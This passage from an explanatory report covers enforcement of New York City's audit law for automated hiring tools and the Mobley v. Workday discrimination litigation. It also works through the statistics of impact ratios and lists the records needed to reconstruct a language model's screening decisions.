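In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audits, searching as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The investigators found reports for fewer than 5% of the employers, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases from violations.

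The published audits are also unlikely to be typical. An employer can see its ratios before deciding whether to keep using a tool or whether the law applies, so bad results may never be published. An average of the published ratios would probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Operators at 311, the city's information line, misdirected about three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. Even a working complaint system could miss violations, because an applicant who receives no notice may not know that software scored the application.

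The law also requires too little information to make an audit of a language model reproducible. A summary must give the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. It doesn't have to include the model version, the prompt or the sampling settings, and the auditor doesn't have to repeat a run. An employer could replace the model or rewrite the prompt a month after the audit, and the summary wouldn't show the change.

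A useful summary would need to include at least the configuration, the number of runs, and separate ratios for each job at the cut-offs employers use. A vendor could keep its prompt confidential but publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Readers could then check that the prompt in use is the one the auditor tested.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

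Workday sells software that large employers use to collect and manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in federal court in California in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and said he was rejected every time. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his lawyers argue that its name could have signaled his race to the software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*.

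Mobley claimed discrimination based on race, age and disability. His main legal difficulty was that Workday was not his prospective employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. He then argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent of the employers that used its software.

The EEOC filed a brief supporting him. Its test, quoted in *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, treats a vendor as an employer's agent if the employer has given it "significant authority to act on the employer's behalf." This may include cases where the employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor administers. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency itself had never sued an employer over its use of AI, even before the 2025 executive order against disparate-impact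 enforcement.

In July 2024 Lin rejected the employment-agency theory but accepted that Workday could be an agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that Mobley alleged employers had delegated part of their hiring authority to the software. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The case therefore depends on disparate impact, which will eventually have to be assessed with statistics.

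Under the agent theory, Lin wrote, Workday would not be liable if it only carried out criteria that the employer had chosen, because it would then be no different from a spreadsheet that the employer used to sort applicants. Vendors whose customers write their own prompts will surely argue that the same is true of their products. That argument is strong for a filter that checks for a license number but much weaker for a prompt that requires "strong communication skills", because the result then depends on how the model interprets the phrase. Roy and colleagues found that even with factual requirements, models differ widely in how often they detect a missing qualification, so two vendors could apply one employer's list of criteria and reject different people.

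An employer can still be liable for discrimination when the vendor is liable too. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

### A collective certified without selection rates

On May 16, 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which people with similar claims can join by opting in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations." They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the application automatically.

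The standard for certification at this stage is low. Lin relied on the complaint and declarations from four other applicants over 40, who said they were rejected from nearly all of the hundreds of jobs they applied for. No one had to show what share of older and younger applicants passed. Certification only allowed other applicants to be told about the case and invited to join. Workday could challenge it after the parties exchanged evidence.

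The order does not specify what counts as a recommendation, and the impact ratio could depend on the definition. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Suppose it gives the following labels to two groups of applicants.

| Label | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 20% |
| Good | 30% | 30% |
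| Fair | 25% | 30% |
| Low | 15% | 20% |

If only "strong" counts as a recommendation, the ratio for older applicants is 0.67. If "good" also counts, it is 0.83, and if everything except "low" counts, it is 0.94. The court told the parties to try to agree on a definition. The employers' records of which labels led to interviews would be a better guide, since recruiters may ignore the difference between "strong" and "good" or never consider applicants rated below "strong".

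Workday objected that its features could have different effects at different employers. Lin replied that when one policy applies to everyone, plaintiffs can prove its net effect with statistics even if some units show no disparity. She cited an earlier case in which Costco had asked for a separate analysis of each region. Her reasoning is reasonable as a rule about who may sue together, but it doesn't make a simple pooled ratio reliable. An expert for either side would do better to use the Mantel–Haenszel test.

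The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate assessments from pymetrics, whose pooled ratios met the four-fifths rule while the ratios for many individual positions did not. Workday's lawyer told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

### The case in late 2026

In July 2025, Lin expanded the case to include applicants scored by HiredScore, which Workday had acquired the year before. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing described the practical effect of a March 2026 ruling on parts of the complaint as "not much, carry on." That June, Lin allowed claims under California law for people who lived outside California and applied for jobs in other states and countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

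This was because the plaintiffs said Workday designed, trained and ran the screening systems from its California headquarters. Lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that defends employers, point out in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that under California law an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, even if the employer would not be. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not raised it in time.

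In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts have held that only employees can bring such claims, so a later appeal could still overturn the ruling and end the age claim.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that they cited a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers.

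Workday answered on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. One opposes the proposed classes, which allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination and could include millions of people. Workday says two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The other filing asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says that for most of them "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored their applications. If Lin agrees, those people would have to sue individually. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

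### The statistics so far

None of these rulings relies on a selection rate or an impact ratio. In 2024 Lin inferred a possible disparity from the number and timing of Mobley's rejections and from his claim that the software had learned from biased data. That was enough to start the exchange of evidence, but one applicant's rejections can't establish adverse impact because they include no one from a comparison group.

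A run of 100 rejections is hard to interpret because applicants' chances of an offer vary. The 2024 totals amount to about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If results were independent, someone with that chance on every application would have about a 1 in 2,700 probability of 100 straight rejections. For someone with a 2% chance each time, the probability is 13%, and a platform this large has many such applicants.

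Workday, the defendant, says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data exchanged in the case don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The court has not ruled on these arguments. If Workday is right about the data, nobody can yet compute the number that the age claim depends on.

Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years or length of experience could stand in for age. A graduation year is a good guide to age for most people who list one, but some older applicants leave it out because they fear age discrimination. Workday pointed out that some of the plaintiffs had omitted signs of their age. An analysis limited to listed years would overstate the disparity if applicants who omit the year pass more often than those who list it, and understate it if they pass less often.

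Workday also disputes causation, pointing out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes it harder to attribute any one rejection to Workday's AI. But people join such a case because employers rejected them, so their declarations would describe rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features made rejection much more likely for older applicants.

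A better test would use all applicants. Suppose that at employers without the AI features, 8% of younger applicants and 6.8% of older ones get interviews, a ratio of 0.85. At employers with the features, the rates are 8% and 5.6%, a ratio of 0.70. Only the second ratio violates the four-fifths rule, but the evidence about the software is the difference between the two ratios. Employers that buy AI features may also differ in other ways from those that don't, so comparing the same employer's ratios before and after it switched a feature on would be better still. Workday has acknowledged that it can see which customers enabled its AI features. If it also has the dates, an expert could make that comparison, but would also need the applicants' ages.

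### What it takes to reconstruct a score

An applicant can sometimes expose a fixed rule without any records. In a case the EEOC settled in 2023, a woman applied to the tutoring company iTutorGroup with her real date of birth and was rejected. She then sent an otherwise identical application with a later date of birth and got an interview. The EEOC alleged that the software rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. With a language model, a single changed result would be much weaker evidence, because the same application can get a different result on the next run.

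Reconstructing a language model's decision therefore takes records that older software didn't need.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The application as the model received it, after conversion to plain text | Checking for conversion errors and rerunning the same input |
| The full prompt, including the job description, the rubric and any instructions the vendor added | Identifying the practice that an applicant is challenging |
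| The model version, the provider's system identifier and the sampling settings | Telling a change in the model from random variation |
| The other candidates in the prompt, and their order | Measuring the effect of position and of competing applications |
| The model's complete reply and the score taken from it | Finding replies that the software misread |
| The cut-off or sort order, and which applications the recruiter opened | Counting who passed in practice |
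| The dates when the employer changed any setting | Comparing results before and after the change |
| The outcome of each stage, with self-reported race, sex and age stored separately | Computing impact ratios |

The last row and the record of who passed are enough to calculate the impact ratio. The other rows are needed to show what caused a disparity, or whether another prompt would have reduced it. They can also help an employer show that a low ratio came from one abandoned prompt and not from its current procedure.

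If the model answers yes or no, the employer should also save the probability of each answer, where the provider makes it available. These probabilities estimate how likely the applicant was to pass, which would otherwise take dozens of reruns to estimate. They don't help much when a model reasons at length before answering, because they depend on the reasoning it happened to write in that run.

Rerunning the scorer can test whether a whole set of records is genuine, though it can't confirm any one applicant's score. Suppose the records show that 400 of 1,000 applicants passed, and a pilot suggests that 200 of the 1,000 have an even chance of passing on each run while the rest always get the same result. The difference in passes between two runs of the same configuration would then have a standard deviation of about ten. If 450 applicants pass in the rerun, the difference of 50 is five standard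 deviations, so the model, the prompt or the records must have changed.

The records are usually spread among several companies. In *Mobley*, Workday hosts the applications, but its contracts bar it from viewing applicants' confidential data without a court order. Employers control their own settings. When a vendor's product sends résumés to another company's language model, that company decides how long the model stays available. An employer's contract should specify who keeps each record and for how long, because the old model may be gone by the time a lawsuit begins.

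Applicants are also trying to see their scores without first proving discrimination. In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold in a California state court, arguing that its candidate evaluations are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law gives people the right to see such reports and dispute errors in them. Eightfold denies the claims. If the court accepts this argument, applicants could learn whether a model had scored them, which Workday says most members of the age-discrimination collective can't show.

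Federal rules generally require private employers to keep application records for one year, or until the end of the case if someone files a charge. The age collective in *Mobley* goes back to September 2020, but the court did not approve a plan for notifying its members until December 2025. By then, an employer that kept records only as long as required and had no reason to expect a claim could have deleted more than four years of them.
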